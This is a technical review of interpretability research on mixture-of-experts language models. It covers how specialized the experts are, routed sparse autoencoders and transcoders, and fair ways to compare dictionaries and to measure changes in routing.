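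The models themselves may also differ. Qwen3 has 128 experts with eight active, which lowers the estimate from 6.25 topics per expert to about 3.1 and leaves each expert more room to specialize. Whole-batch load balancing may also have made Qwen3's experts more specialized, but OpenAI has not reported the batch size for gpt-oss-20b.

Wang and colleagues found that in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly the same experts. The experts differed only once the model began to write its answer. They suspect that these layers mostly prepare the standard opening of the model's response, and removing the chat formatting weakened the effect. An expert may therefore have a different role when the model reads text than when it writes.

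Increasing the number of experts is not enough to give each one a single topic. The small model in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* has 1,024 experts per layer, each with a single neuron. Based on the words each expert promotes, only about 15 percent are clear specialists and 65 percent are moderately polysemantic.

### Expert 72

Expert 72 in the Qwen3 study handles both coding algorithms and physical fitness, and its classification depends on the definitions used. Zhuo and colleagues group it with the computing experts, which makes it look like part of an orderly division of labor. Under Lasy and colleagues' definitions, it is a clear example of superposed specialization. A label based only on its strongest activations might miss one of the two themes.

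At least a dozen of the 128 labels, like expert 72's, combine subjects with no obvious connection, such as Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics (expert 3), string manipulation and recipes (expert 70), or financial news and weather forecasts (expert 39). Some of these pairs could reflect a shared task, since financial news and weather forecasts both describe numbers that rise and fall. A shared task is harder to identify for binary search and muscle exercises.

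A dozen is probably too low. The prompt GPT-5.5 used to name experts set a nine-word limit, referred to "a few" experts with several unrelated themes, and included an instruction to drop lesser themes that did not fit. The RouterInterp prompt instead required the language model to keep every distinct role, so the two sets of descriptions would have differed somewhat even for the same expert.

### Which disagreements are real

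The findings appear to conflict largely because the studies ask different questions. An expert can be important to one subject and also be used for others. Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, tripled the routing weight of the expert most closely tied to mathematics in each of ten MoE models. Every model did better on a sample of math questions, with gains of 3 to 45 percent. The study compared these results only with the unmodified models, so boosting another expert might have helped as much. The experiment also doesn't show what else these experts do. Lasy and colleagues make the same point about experts that favor one language. An expert that often runs on Spanish text, for example, may run mostly on other text.

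The gap between F1 scores of 0.8 and 0.3 also comes mostly from how they were measured, as does the apparent contradiction between 11 clusters and a coherent specialty.

The disagreement is about how much of an expert's work its main theme accounts for. A short label is a good summary if the Java expert's 87 percent is typical, but it leaves out more than half of what an expert does if 44 percent is typical. The evidence from Qwen3 favors a high figure for some experts, but Zhuo and colleagues measured only four.

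It is also unclear whether unrelated topics share an expert because that is useful or because there are too few experts to separate them. The below-chance cluster counts favor the second explanation, as does the overlap between experts in Qwen3, which is greatest among experts with related themes. The evidence so far suggests that experts have real but incomplete specialties, along with unrelated roles.

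### A test on the same layer

Both methods should be applied to the same layer, and layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B is the obvious choice. Zhuo and colleagues have released an SAE for its output, and Qwen-Scope includes SAEs for the residual stream at every layer. If both releases used the same version of the model, nobody would have to train a new SAE.

For each expert, researchers could take equal numbers of features that predict its selection and features that it writes. They should sample both sets once at random and once in proportion to how often the features activate, then describe all the features with the same prompt and cluster them together. Shuffling the features among experts would provide a baseline for both sets. The main results should be the share of each expert's features that fall in its largest cluster and, alongside it, the number of clusters.

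If the written features were coherent and the selecting features were scattered, both studies would be right, but about different sets of features. If both sets were coherent in Qwen3, the remaining disagreement would probably come from differences between the models. Repeating the test on OLMoE would check that.

For a fair comparison, RouterInterp descriptions, whole-expert labels and labels from written features should have the same maximum length, and the same model should score them on the same passages. Reporting recall and false-alarm rates would keep the results from depending on the balance of positive and negative passages. Separate scores would show whether each label works better on passages where the expert contributes strongly or on those where it runs but contributes little.

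Removing experts is the only way to show whether the model depends on these roles. Researchers could disable expert 72 and measure how much worse the model predicts text about algorithms, fitness and several unrelated subjects. If the expert serves only computing, the loss should rise only on text about algorithms. If both roles matter, the loss should rise on algorithms and fitness and stay nearly the same on the other subjects. If the expert performs one task that is common in both, the loss should also rise on other text that needs that task.

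The control would be randomly chosen experts that run equally often on the same text, because an expert can't affect text on which it doesn't run. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, blocking one expert lowered the probability of time-related words by 34 percent, but blocking an expert for numbers had no effect because the router rarely selected it on the test prompts.

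Removing one expert from Qwen3 may have too small an effect to measure, so the test should also disable groups of experts with the same theme. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* describes disabling up to 25 experts at once in a later version of this model and rescaling the routing weights to keep the layer's output in its normal range. It would also help to follow Salomone and colleagues, who specified each group's expected role before removing anything and checked the results with different texts and measures. Most of the apparent specialization in their model disappeared under those checks.

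A final step could be to disable those of expert 72's 768 neurons that write its fitness features, and check whether its work on algorithms also gets worse. If it didn't, the expert would effectively be two smaller experts that happen to share a router score, and a dictionary for that expert could separate the two roles, which a label for the whole expert can't do. If it did, the two roles would share neurons, and interpreting those neurons one at a time would be misleading.

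## Does routing inside a dictionary make training cheaper?

Separating an expert's roles can require a dictionary with very many features, and wide dictionaries take a lot of compute to train. Several researchers have tried to reduce that compute by putting a router inside the dictionary. These dictionaries learn their own routers, whereas an expert-aligned dictionary reuses the model's router.

Most of this work is on dense models. The papers call the parts of a routed dictionary "experts", but these parts are unrelated to the experts of an MoE model, so "banks" is a less confusing name.

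### Where the computation goes

TopK makes decoding cheap, because only the active features contribute to the reconstruction. With a budget of 100 and a model width of 2,048, decoding takes about 205,000 multiplications per token. But finding the 100 largest activations means computing all of them, so the encoder has to score every feature. With 131,072 features, as in the larger Qwen-Scope SAEs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, that takes

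131,072 × 2,048 ≈ 268 million multiplications

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) explain in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* that existing GPU code already exploits sparsity in every major step of training, including the gradients, except scoring. Scoring therefore takes most of the training time, and storing the scores takes most of the memory. A batch of 8,192 tokens produces over a billion scores, and TopK discards nearly all of them.

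Their Switch SAE divides the features into banks and opens one bank per token. With 64 banks of 2,048 features each, the router and the open bank together need

64 × 2,048 + 2,048 × 2,048 ≈ 4.3 million multiplications

This is 62 times fewer than the full encoder needs, and there are 64 times fewer feature scores to store.

### How a Switch SAE works

For one activation x, the steps are as follows.

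1. The router subtracts a learned bias from x and multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per bank. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
2. The router selects the bank i with the highest probability p_i.
3. The SAE subtracts a second bias b from x. Bank i scores its own features and keeps the k largest.
4. The bank's decoder turns these into an output E_i(x − b).
5. The SAE multiplies this output by p_i and adds the bias back:

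x̂ = p_i E_i(x − b) + b

Multiplying by p_i allows the router to learn. Selecting the top bank is all-or-nothing. A tiny change in the router's weights usually leaves the selection unchanged, so the selection alone provides no useful gradient. But the change does slightly alter p_i, and therefore the reconstruction error. The multiplication also makes a feature's contribution depend on the router's probability as well as the feature's own activation.

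Training also needs a load-balancing term, which has the same form as in MoE models:

L = average ‖x − x̂‖² + α d N Σ f_i P_i

N, f_i and P_i mean the same as before, but for banks instead of experts. The model's width d appears because the squared error grows with it. Mudide and colleagues tried values of α from 0.001 to 100 and chose 3, though the results were not very sensitive to α.

### Equal computation and equal width

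The main experiments used the 768-dimensional residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and about 820 million tokens of web text. The baseline was a TopK SAE with 24,576 features.

In the comparison at equal computation, each bank of a Switch SAE was as wide as the whole baseline, so the Switch SAEs with two, four or eight banks had up to 196,608 features. They reconstructed the stream better than the baseline and damaged the model's predictions less.

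The equal-width comparison divided 24,576 features among 16 to 128 banks. These Switch SAEs did consistently worse than the TopK SAE, though mostly better than older designs. With 128 banks, each bank has only 192 features, so a budget of 128 active features leaves little for TopK to select.

Switch SAEs often matched a TopK SAE's error with about a tenth of the computation, but they needed more features. The difference in feature count shrank as the dictionaries grew. Equal computation is the right comparison for someone with a limited training budget, but each feature also takes memory and has to be labeled before anyone can use it, so needing more features for the same quality is a disadvantage.

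An earlier blog post, also titled *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, describes the method as training five times faster. At equal computation per step, the Switch SAEs took fewer than 20,000 steps to reach the error that the TopK SAE reached after 100,000. The speedup is measured in training steps, not hours, and the Switch SAEs had two to eight times as many features.

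How much routing worsens an SAE's reconstructions also depends on the site. The table compares SAEs of equal width with a budget of 64. The Switch SAEs have eight banks. Loss recovered is 100 percent if the model predicts text as well with the reconstruction as with the real activation, and zero if it does no better than with the activation set to zero.

| Site | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, Switch | Loss recovered, TopK | Loss recovered, Switch |
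|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small layer 8, residual stream | 98.9% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| GPT-2 Small layer 8, attention output | 84.6% | 80.3% | 93.8% | 84.8% |
| GPT-2 Small layer 8, feed-forward output | 78.2% | 73.3% | 86.8% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B layer 12, residual stream | 96.1% | 95.5% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

Mudide and colleagues conclude that routing does little harm on the residual stream and much more on the outputs of sublayers. Part of this contrast comes from the residual stream being easy to reconstruct, since the unexplained variance rises by 15 to 28 percent in all four rows. But the damage to predictions does differ, as the share of loss not recovered rises by about half for the feed-forward output and more than doubles for the attention output. This suggests that a Switch SAE may work poorly on the summed output of an MoE layer, which is also a feed-forward output.

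### Duplicate features across banks

A Switch SAE uses only one bank of features per token, so that bank has to contain every feature needed to reconstruct the token's activation. If the router sends tokens from news, fiction and code to different banks, each bank has to learn its own copy of any feature useful in all three, such as one for quotation marks.

Mudide and colleagues counted a feature as a copy if its decoder had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another feature's decoder. TopK SAEs had almost no copies, but 5 to 10 percent of the features in Switch SAEs were copies. Larger sparsity budgets reduced the share of copies.

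Exact copies therefore waste at most about a tenth of the dictionary, but looser overlap is more widespread. In a Switch SAE with 16 banks, every pair of banks was more alike than two random blocks of features from a TopK SAE. The researchers suggest that copies could also make steering and circuit tracing harder, but they did not test this. For example, someone who wants to suppress a concept would have to find every copy of its feature.

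Commenters on the blog post predicted this problem, and one suggested keeping a single bank always active for common features, which would be the dictionary's equivalent of a shared expert.

### Opening several banks at once

*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) proposes a different remedy, Scale SAE. Its router activates several banks for each token, and TopK then selects the strongest features across all the active banks, so features that occur together no longer have to share a bank.

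The second change is feature scaling. Each bank's encoder matrix W_i is split into the average of its rows, W̄_i, and the deviations from that average, which are then enlarged:

Ŵ_i = W̄_i + (1 + ω)(W_i − W̄_i)

Training sets ω, and its learned value was always positive. Exaggerating the differences between features should make them respond to different inputs. However, feature scaling doesn't let the encoder represent anything new, because training could reach any Ŵ_i by changing W_i alone, so any benefit must come from making a good encoder easier to find.

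The paper reports 24 percent lower reconstruction error and 99 percent less redundancy than existing routed dictionaries. At budgets of 32, 64 and 128, the error was 37 to 43 percent lower than the next-best baseline's.

These results come only from layer 8 of GPT-2, and the unrouted baselines were very weak. Scale SAE had 24,576 features, of which 768 were in open banks. To match its computation, the TopK and Gated SAEs had 768 features in total, no more than the number of dimensions in the stream. Even against these baselines, Scale SAE's loss recovered was only comparable to the TopK SAE's.

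The computation wasn't quite equal either, because the router in the version with 256 banks needs 256 × 768 multiplications, which adds a third to the encoder's computation.

Surprisingly, the Switch SAE did not beat the TopK SAE in this study, even though it had 32 times as many features. Mudide and colleagues had found a clear advantage for it at equal computation. *Beyond Redundancy* attributes the poor result to duplicate features, but duplicates can't cancel out a 32-fold advantage in size if they take up only a tenth of the dictionary. The banks in this study had 768 features each instead of 24,576, which may be too few to represent a token fully. Training was also unstable when only one bank was active.

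That instability is a reason to take the main idea seriously despite the weak baselines. Opening a second bank made training stable and greatly reduced the error, while opening more than two added little. Some features were still redundant. For the word "apples" in a sentence about fruit, two features in the same bank both stood for Apple the company.

### A cheaper encoder without a router

Routing is not the only way to make scoring cheaper. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, build each feature from two reusable detectors. The encoder has h groups, each with m detectors of one kind and n of another, and every pair within a group makes one feature. If the two detectors give u and v, the feature's activation before TopK is

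√(uv) if both are positive, and zero otherwise

This gives hmn features from h(m + n) scores. With m = n = 4, a dictionary of 131,072 features needs 65,536 scores, which halves the encoder's multiplications to 134 million.

In tests on two dense models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, the method cut encoder computation by more than 40 percent and lowered explained variance by less than one percent. The measured time for a complete training step also grew more slowly with model width than it did for an ordinary SAE.

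A halving is small compared with the 62-fold reduction from routing, and the method still computes an activation for every feature, so it doesn't save the memory those activations use. But every feature remains available on every token, so the dictionary doesn't need to learn copies of the same feature. The two methods can also be combined. On Gemma 2 2B, a Switch SAE with eight banks did about as well with this encoder as with its usual one.

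### Routed replacements for a feed-forward layer

Routing can also help to imitate a layer's computation, as a transcoder does. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, propose the Mixture of Decoders for this. It computes a full set of hidden units z, as many as the original layer has neurons, and passes them through a few of N linear sublayers:

y = Σ a_n W_n z, with W_n = diag(c_n) D

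A gate sets most of the a_n to zero. Storing tens of thousands of separate matrices would be impossible, so all sublayers share one matrix D. Sublayer n differs only in its vector c_n, which rescales each coordinate of Dz. The formula then simplifies to

y = (Σ a_n c_n) ⊙ (D z)

A transcoder with K active features can only combine K fixed directions, whereas a single sublayer here can write in as many dimensions as D allows.

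The researchers compared this design with transcoders of the same size on four dense models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every sparsity level, the models predicted text better when a Mixture of Decoders replaced the layer than when a transcoder did. At the strictest levels, its reconstruction error was up to ten times lower. Individual sublayers did about as well as transcoder features in tests of concept detection and steering. One sublayer also became active all the time and handled processing that every token needs, although the design did not require a shared expert.

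The design doesn't save computation, because the gate has to score every sublayer just as an encoder scores every feature. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gate scores 86,015 sublayers. With the hidden units and D included, the design needs about 340 million multiplications per token, compared with 302 million for the encoder of the matching transcoder. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge the computation the gate requires and suggest a hierarchy of gates to reduce it.

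Anthropic's MOLT, from Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, does reduce the amount of scoring. It replaces a layer with

f(x) = Σ φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

where e_t determines when transform t is active, b_t is its threshold, φ is the activation function, and U_t V_t is a matrix of limited rank. In the best mix they found, there were two transforms of rank 256 for every one of rank 512, then four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and 16 of rank 32. These 31 transforms have about as many weights as 2,575 transcoder features, so a MOLT computes 83 times fewer scores than a transcoder of the same size. Each active transform then costs more than an active feature, because x has to pass through its two matrices.

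The researchers trained MOLTs and transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the same number of active units, the smallest MOLTs had a lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times the computation (32 times as many weights and 32 times as many steps). The researchers caution that poor tuning may have held back the largest transcoders. In another model, a MOLT's response to small changes in its input matched the original layer's more closely than a transcoder's did.

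Counting active units makes both designs look simpler than they are. An active transcoder feature adds a multiple of one direction, while an active MOLT transform can add any vector in a space of up to 512 dimensions, so a small number of active transforms can still leave a lot to explain. Lindsey and colleagues found that the conditions that activate a transform were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but the transform's effect was harder to interpret. In one case, a feature for France activated a feature for Paris through a transform that itself stood for France, so the transform explained very little about how the two features were connected.

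Still, transforms could give simpler explanations of some computations. The team's transcoders had used a separate feature for each case of addition, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. One transform could in principle cover many such cases.

### Why routing might suit a dense model

*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) argues that a routed dictionary can fit a dense layer's activations, even though the layer uses all its neurons on every token, because those activations are sparse combinations of concepts.

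Suppose every input is a combination of k directions out of a list of m, and that the directions are nearly perpendicular. Take a routed layer with one single-neuron expert per direction. The router selects the k experts whose directions are present, and expert i computes A v_i (v_i · x), where A is the linear map to be imitated. Adding these up gives

Σ A v_i (v_i · x) ≈ A x

with a small error from the overlap between directions. Only k neurons run, however large the layer is. Without such structure, this fails. Boix-Adsera proves that if inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a routed layer with fewer than d/2 active neurons can't even copy its input accurately, unless it has an enormous number of possible expert combinations.

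Boix-Adsera trained routed and unrouted networks to imitate the middle feed-forward layer of each of three small dense models. In some cases, the routed network explained as much variance as the unrouted one with an eighth as many active neurons. This advantage almost disappeared on random inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, so it depends on structure in the activations beyond their mean and covariance.

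This supports routing in general but not the Switch SAE's choice of a single bank. In the proof, the router picks a separate expert for each concept, so concepts can combine freely. A Switch SAE has to draw them all from one bank, which causes the duplicates. The theory fits better with opening several small banks, as Scale SAE does.

An always-open bank of neurons also improved reconstruction in the experiments. With 256 active neurons in the smallest model, a fully routed network left 2.97 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.28 percent when half of the neurons were always active. Neither the Switch SAE nor Scale SAE has such a bank.

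Counting active neurons leaves out the router's computation, though, and the router had to score 10,000 or 100,000 experts. Boix-Adsera reduced this computation by factoring the router's matrix into two thin ones, which also improved accuracy. For Pythia-410M with 100,000 experts, this cuts the router's multiplications from about 102 million to 26 million, which is still three times as many as the original layer needs in total.

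### From multiplications to hours

No published result shows that a Switch SAE takes less time to train. Mudide and colleagues calculated the computation from the number of weights in use. A commenter who read the code released with the blog post noted that it seemed to run the full encoder and then discard the scores from the other banks, which would save nothing. The author replied that wide SAEs did take much longer to train than narrow ones, and hoped to save time by placing banks on separate GPUs. The later paper still describes this speed-up as expected.

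The gain will probably be less than 62-fold. In a batch of 8,192 tokens, almost every bank will receive at least one token, so the GPU still has to read nearly all 268 million encoder weights from memory. A full encoder uses each weight 8,192 times per read, but with 64 equally busy banks, each weight is used only 128 times, so the GPU may spend much of its time waiting for memory. Larger batches would reduce this waiting because each weight would be used more times per read.

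Routing doesn't normally reduce the optimizer's work, because the optimizer still updates all 537 million encoder and decoder weights at every step. This work is small compared with the 2.2 trillion multiplications of a full encoder on that batch, but not compared with the 35 billion of a routed one. Routing also adds the work of sorting tokens by bank and, if the banks are on different GPUs, moving tokens between them.

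The only timing from an MoE model is discouraging. Bistras and Johnson's expert-aligned dictionaries trained slightly more slowly than a control that scored far more features, though the code was not optimized for speed.

Collecting the activations also requires running the language model, which may take more compute than training the dictionary. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so reaching its middle layer takes roughly 1.5 billion multiplications. A full encoder at that layer adds 268 million. If sparse code makes the compute for the other training steps negligible, cutting the encoder's multiplications to 4.3 million would save only about 15 percent of the total.

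Routing saves a much larger share of the computation when many dictionaries share one pass through the model. Full encoders at all 48 layers would need about 12.9 billion multiplications per token, on top of 3 billion for the model. Routing would reduce the total from 15.9 billion to 3.2 billion, a factor of five. Storing activations and reusing them for several training runs would also increase the share that routing saves. Routing is therefore most promising for large sets of wide dictionaries like Qwen-Scope, and least useful for a single SAE at one layer.

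No published dictionary with its own learned router appears to have been trained on an MoE model. The Switch SAE, Scale SAE and Mixture of Decoders studies all used dense models, and Anthropic describes the layer that its MOLT imitates as an ordinary feed-forward layer. A direct test could use the residual stream of Qwen3-30B-A3B to compare a full encoder with one divided into 64 banks. The divided encoder would open one bank in some runs and several in others, with and without an extra bank that is always open. The test would measure the GPU hours each design needs to reach the same loss recovered, including the time spent collecting activations.

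## Comparing dictionaries at different sites on equal terms

Explained variance can rank two dictionaries that reconstruct the same target, but the residual stream, a layer's summed output and the separate expert outputs are different targets. A dictionary at one site can therefore score higher than a dictionary at another site and still have a larger error.

### Two worked examples

Suppose the residual stream after an MoE layer has a variance of 100 and the layer's update has a variance of 4. An SAE that explains 98 percent of the stream leaves an error of

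(1 − 0.98) × 100 = 2

which is half the variance of the update. A whole-layer dictionary that explains only 75 percent of the update leaves an error of 0.25 × 4 = 1. The dictionary with the lower score has the smaller error.

The SAE's error may fall mostly on what earlier layers wrote, so the SAE doesn't necessarily lose half of the update. To check, one could reconstruct the stream just before and just after the layer and estimate the update as the difference between the two reconstructions. With a score of 98 percent, the errors in the two reconstructions could be nearly identical, in which case they cancel and the estimate is good. They could also be unrelated, and if each is 2, the estimate has an error of 4 and explains none of the update.

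Adding up experts' outputs causes a different problem. Suppose two experts' weighted outputs each have a variance of 100, and an expert-aligned dictionary explains 95 percent of each, leaving an error variance of 5 per expert. If the errors are uncorrelated, the sum has an error variance of 10, but the share of the sum's variance that the dictionary explains also depends on how the two outputs are correlated.

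| Correlation between the two outputs | Variance of the sum | Error in the sum | Explained variance of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 0 | 200 | 10 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 380 | 10 | 97% |

In the first row the outputs mostly cancel, but the errors don't. If the two errors were identical, the error in the sum would be 20 and the dictionary would explain none of it. In general, if e_j is the error for expert j,

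‖Σ g_j e_j‖² = Σ g_j² ‖e_j‖² + 2 Σ g_i g_j (e_i · e_j)

where the last sum runs over pairs of experts. The component score that Bistras and Johnson report includes only the first term on the right. With eight active experts, it leaves out 28 pairs on every token.

An SAE and a transcoder with the same target still have different tasks, because only the SAE receives the target as its input. Ladner and Althoff (*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026) calculated bounds on how far dictionary outputs for small dense models can depart from the original activations when a sentence is reworded. The gap was generally larger for transcoders, as they expected.

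### Matching one budget unmatches another

A fair comparison should match the numbers of stored, scored and active features, the training tokens and the computation, but it can't match all of these at once. The table shows this for SAEs on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects eight of 128 experts per token.

| | Whole-layer SAE | Expert-aligned SAE, same features stored | Expert-aligned SAE, same features scored |
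|---|---|---|---|
| Features stored | 65,536 | 65,536 | 1,048,576 |
| Features scored per token | 65,536 | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Features active per token | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Encoder and decoder weights | 268 million | 268 million | 4.3 billion |
| Encoder multiplications per token | 134 million | 8.4 million | 134 million |
| Share of tokens on which a feature can activate | all | 1 in 16 | 1 in 16 |

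With 16 times as much text, each feature in the middle column would have as many chances to activate as a feature in the first. The total encoder computation would then be equal, but collecting the activations would take 16 times as much computation.

Matching the number of active features doesn't make the comparison equal either. If eight experts write one concept together, the whole-layer SAE can represent it with one feature, while the expert-aligned SAE may need eight. The whole-layer SAE can also combine its features more freely. Specifying which 32 of its 65,536 features are active takes about 394 bits, while specifying four in each of eight open banks takes about 251 bits, plus 40 for the router's choice of experts. The number of stored features can also be misleading, because divided dictionaries may contain duplicates, as *Beyond Redundancy* found.

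How many training tokens an SAE needs depends on the measure. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three dense models with between 5 million and 500 million tokens. With 25 million, the reconstructions generally preserved the model's predictions almost as well as with 500 million. The features needed more tokens to stabilize. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 percent of features after 5 million tokens closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE, and 29 percent did after 50 million. Bistras and Johnson's ten million tokens might therefore be enough to compare reconstructions, though each of their banks trains on only a sixteenth of those tokens. Ten million is probably too few for conclusions about individual features.

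The choice of training text or activations also affects how dictionaries score. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with a method that picks activations that are far apart. This method gave better automatic interpretation scores in 79 percent of matched comparisons, but random sampling preserved the model's predictions better. Sampling extra text for rarely used experts could have similar side effects, so dictionaries at different sites should be trained on the same tokens.

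Since no single way of matching budgets is fair, it would be better to train dictionaries of several sizes at each site and plot quality against each budget in turn. If one site gives the best quality on every plot, the choice of budget doesn't matter.

### Predictions after a substitution

The most direct shared measure is how much worse the model predicts text when a reconstruction replaces the real activation. One can report the rise in loss, or the KL divergence between the original probabilities p and the new ones q:

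KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t)), summed over possible next tokens t

Loss recovered is less suitable because it compares the increase in loss from the reconstruction with the increase from setting the activation to zero, which varies by site. Suppose a model's loss is 2.00 and a reconstruction raises it to 2.08. If setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss to 10, loss recovered is 99 percent. If setting one MoE layer's output to zero raises the loss only to 2.20, a reconstruction with the same loss of 2.08 scores 60 percent. Such a small increase is plausible, since Engmann and colleagues found that most early layers of OLMoE barely needed seven of their eight active experts.

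Substitutions also differ in how much of the computation they replace. *RouteVerify* (2026), a paper on checking reasoning steps, describes replacing the router's scores, the routed experts' combined output or the residual stream after the layer. It cautions that replacing the stream changes more of the computation, so a larger effect there doesn't show that routing is unimportant. Similarly, an SAE on the stream replaces the work of all earlier layers. Substituting only the SAE's estimate of the layer's update, as in the first worked example, would be closer to a test of a whole-layer dictionary.

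Researchers also need to specify how many layers they replace. When transcoders replace a model's feed-forward layers together, as in *Circuit Tracing*, errors can build up from layer to layer, so a dictionary that works well alone may work badly in a full set.

Good predictions don't guarantee accurate or readable features. Later layers can compensate for errors, and training can target predictions directly, as with the pruned neurons that predicted text better than transcoders but reconstructed the layer worse.

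### Jacobians and stability across seeds

Jacobian agreement tests whether a transcoder responds to small input changes the way the layer does. It is less useful for an SAE on the layer's output, because the real layer still computes the SAE's input. The usual score is a cosine similarity, which ignores size, so a transcoder that responds half as strongly as the layer can get a perfect score.

In an MoE layer, the routing weights add a second term to the Jacobian:

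J = Σ g_j J_j + Σ E_j(x) (∇g_j)ᵀ

Here J_j is the Jacobian of expert j, and ∇g_j is the derivative of its routing weight. An expert-aligned transcoder can take g_j and its derivative from the model's router, while a whole-layer transcoder has to learn their effect. Reporting the two terms separately would show how much of an expert-aligned transcoder's advantage comes from using the router.

Stability across seeds, the share of features that reappear after retraining, can be measured at any site. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured it for a transcoder on a dense layer of Gemma 3 4B and for an SAE on the same layer's output. Each had 262,144 features and a budget of 64. About 7.8 percent of the transcoder's features reappeared, compared with 4.8 percent of the SAE's. In both, most of the features that reappeared matched neurons.

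A stable feature may still be meaningless, because features that barely move during training would appear stable if two runs started from the same random weights. In a TopK transcoder for that layer, the encoders of features that didn't match neurons had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their starting weights. The runs should therefore use different initial weights as well as a different order of training text.

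### Tests of individual features

The other shared measures test features one at a time or in small groups. SAEBench, the standard set of such tests, includes several. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six by repeating each test on the same SAE, following scores during training, and using artificial data with known features to see whether better SAEs scored higher.

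Chanin found that a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets was the most reliable of the six tests. With a single feature, a difference of only 0.004 between two scores was distinguishable from noise. But a feature can score well without representing the concept, as the neurons in the word-pair test did. The test is also biased against expert-aligned dictionaries when several experts write a concept, because each bank's feature is inactive whenever its expert doesn't run. Running the probe with eight features as well as one would show how much this matters.

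Automatic interpretation scores don't show whether the model uses a feature. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data sometimes scored higher. For expert-aligned features, the score also depends on the negative examples. If most of them come from text that the expert never processes, a description of the expert's general subject may score well. Taking negative examples from tokens that the same expert processes would make the test stricter.

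Targeted ablation removes features linked to one concept and checks whether other concepts survive. SAEBench has two versions that measure the effect on classifiers:

- Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most important to a classifier for one class, such as a profession, and compares the damage with that to classifiers for other classes.
- Spurious correlation removal starts from a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained only on male doctors, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

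Chanin recommends using neither test. With 500 features removed, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained. With 50 removed, the average score on the first test was 0.094, and two runs had to differ by 0.083 to be distinguishable from noise. A third test, RAVEL, measures changes in the model's own answers. It alters one attribute of an entity and checks whether related entities stay the same. For MoE models, one could remove the features for a concept and measure the loss on text about that concept and on other text. The removed vectors should have the same length at each site, because a feature from one expert may account for only part of a concept.

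A dictionary may also score highly on these tests after learning very little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some weights held at or near random values. These SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
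| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts with RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This is a serious problem for all four measures, but "partly random" covers a wide range. In one version, each decoder direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at least 0.8. It could still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a direction orthogonal to its starting one, which leaves room to learn something real.

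The same researchers tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent. The missing features were mostly rare. It is encouraging that work on MoE models usually uses TopK, but explained variance alone couldn't have identified it as the best.

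A comparison between sites should therefore include a partly random dictionary at each site and report how far the trained dictionary outperforms it. It should also use several seeds. When Chanin compared four very similar SAE designs, in many of the tests a different design scored best for each of the three training seeds.

### Do later routers still choose the same experts?

Substituting a reconstruction changes the input to later routers. No published study appears to have measured how often those routers then choose different experts. The closest SAE work studies routing in the unmodified model. Lasy and colleagues predicted routing from features, and *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) used an SAE to examine routing patterns in DeepSeek R1.

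If the substitution changes a router's input by e, the same experts stay selected as long as

(w_m − w_j) · e < s_j − s_m

for every selected expert j and unselected expert m, where s is an expert's original score and w its row of the router matrix. As *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (2026) explains for compressed models, an error too small to close the gap in scores changes nothing, while a larger one changes the set of experts. An error of a given length can therefore be harmless in one direction and cause a switch in another, and explained variance doesn't distinguish the two.

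The best available evidence on how errors affect routing comes from quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. This introduces small errors throughout the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in a 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 31 percent of tokens got a different top expert and 87 percent got a different set of eight, although the routers kept their full precision. An SAE that leaves several percent of the stream unexplained could easily have a similar effect, but its errors may point in different directions from quantization errors, so this needs a direct test.

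Changed routing isn't always harmful, since an expert with a nearly equal router score may work just as well. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) makes this point about models that combine the weights of several others. But *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (2026) simulated 4-bit storage of OLMoE's attention cache and attributed about 31 percent of the resulting damage to changed routes.

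*EAC-MoE* (2025) separated the two kinds of damage in quantized models by running the quantized model with the original model's expert choices, and the original model with the quantized model's choices. In the models tested, the changed choices alone made predictions significantly worse, and restoring the original choices improved the quantized model. The same method would work for dictionaries.

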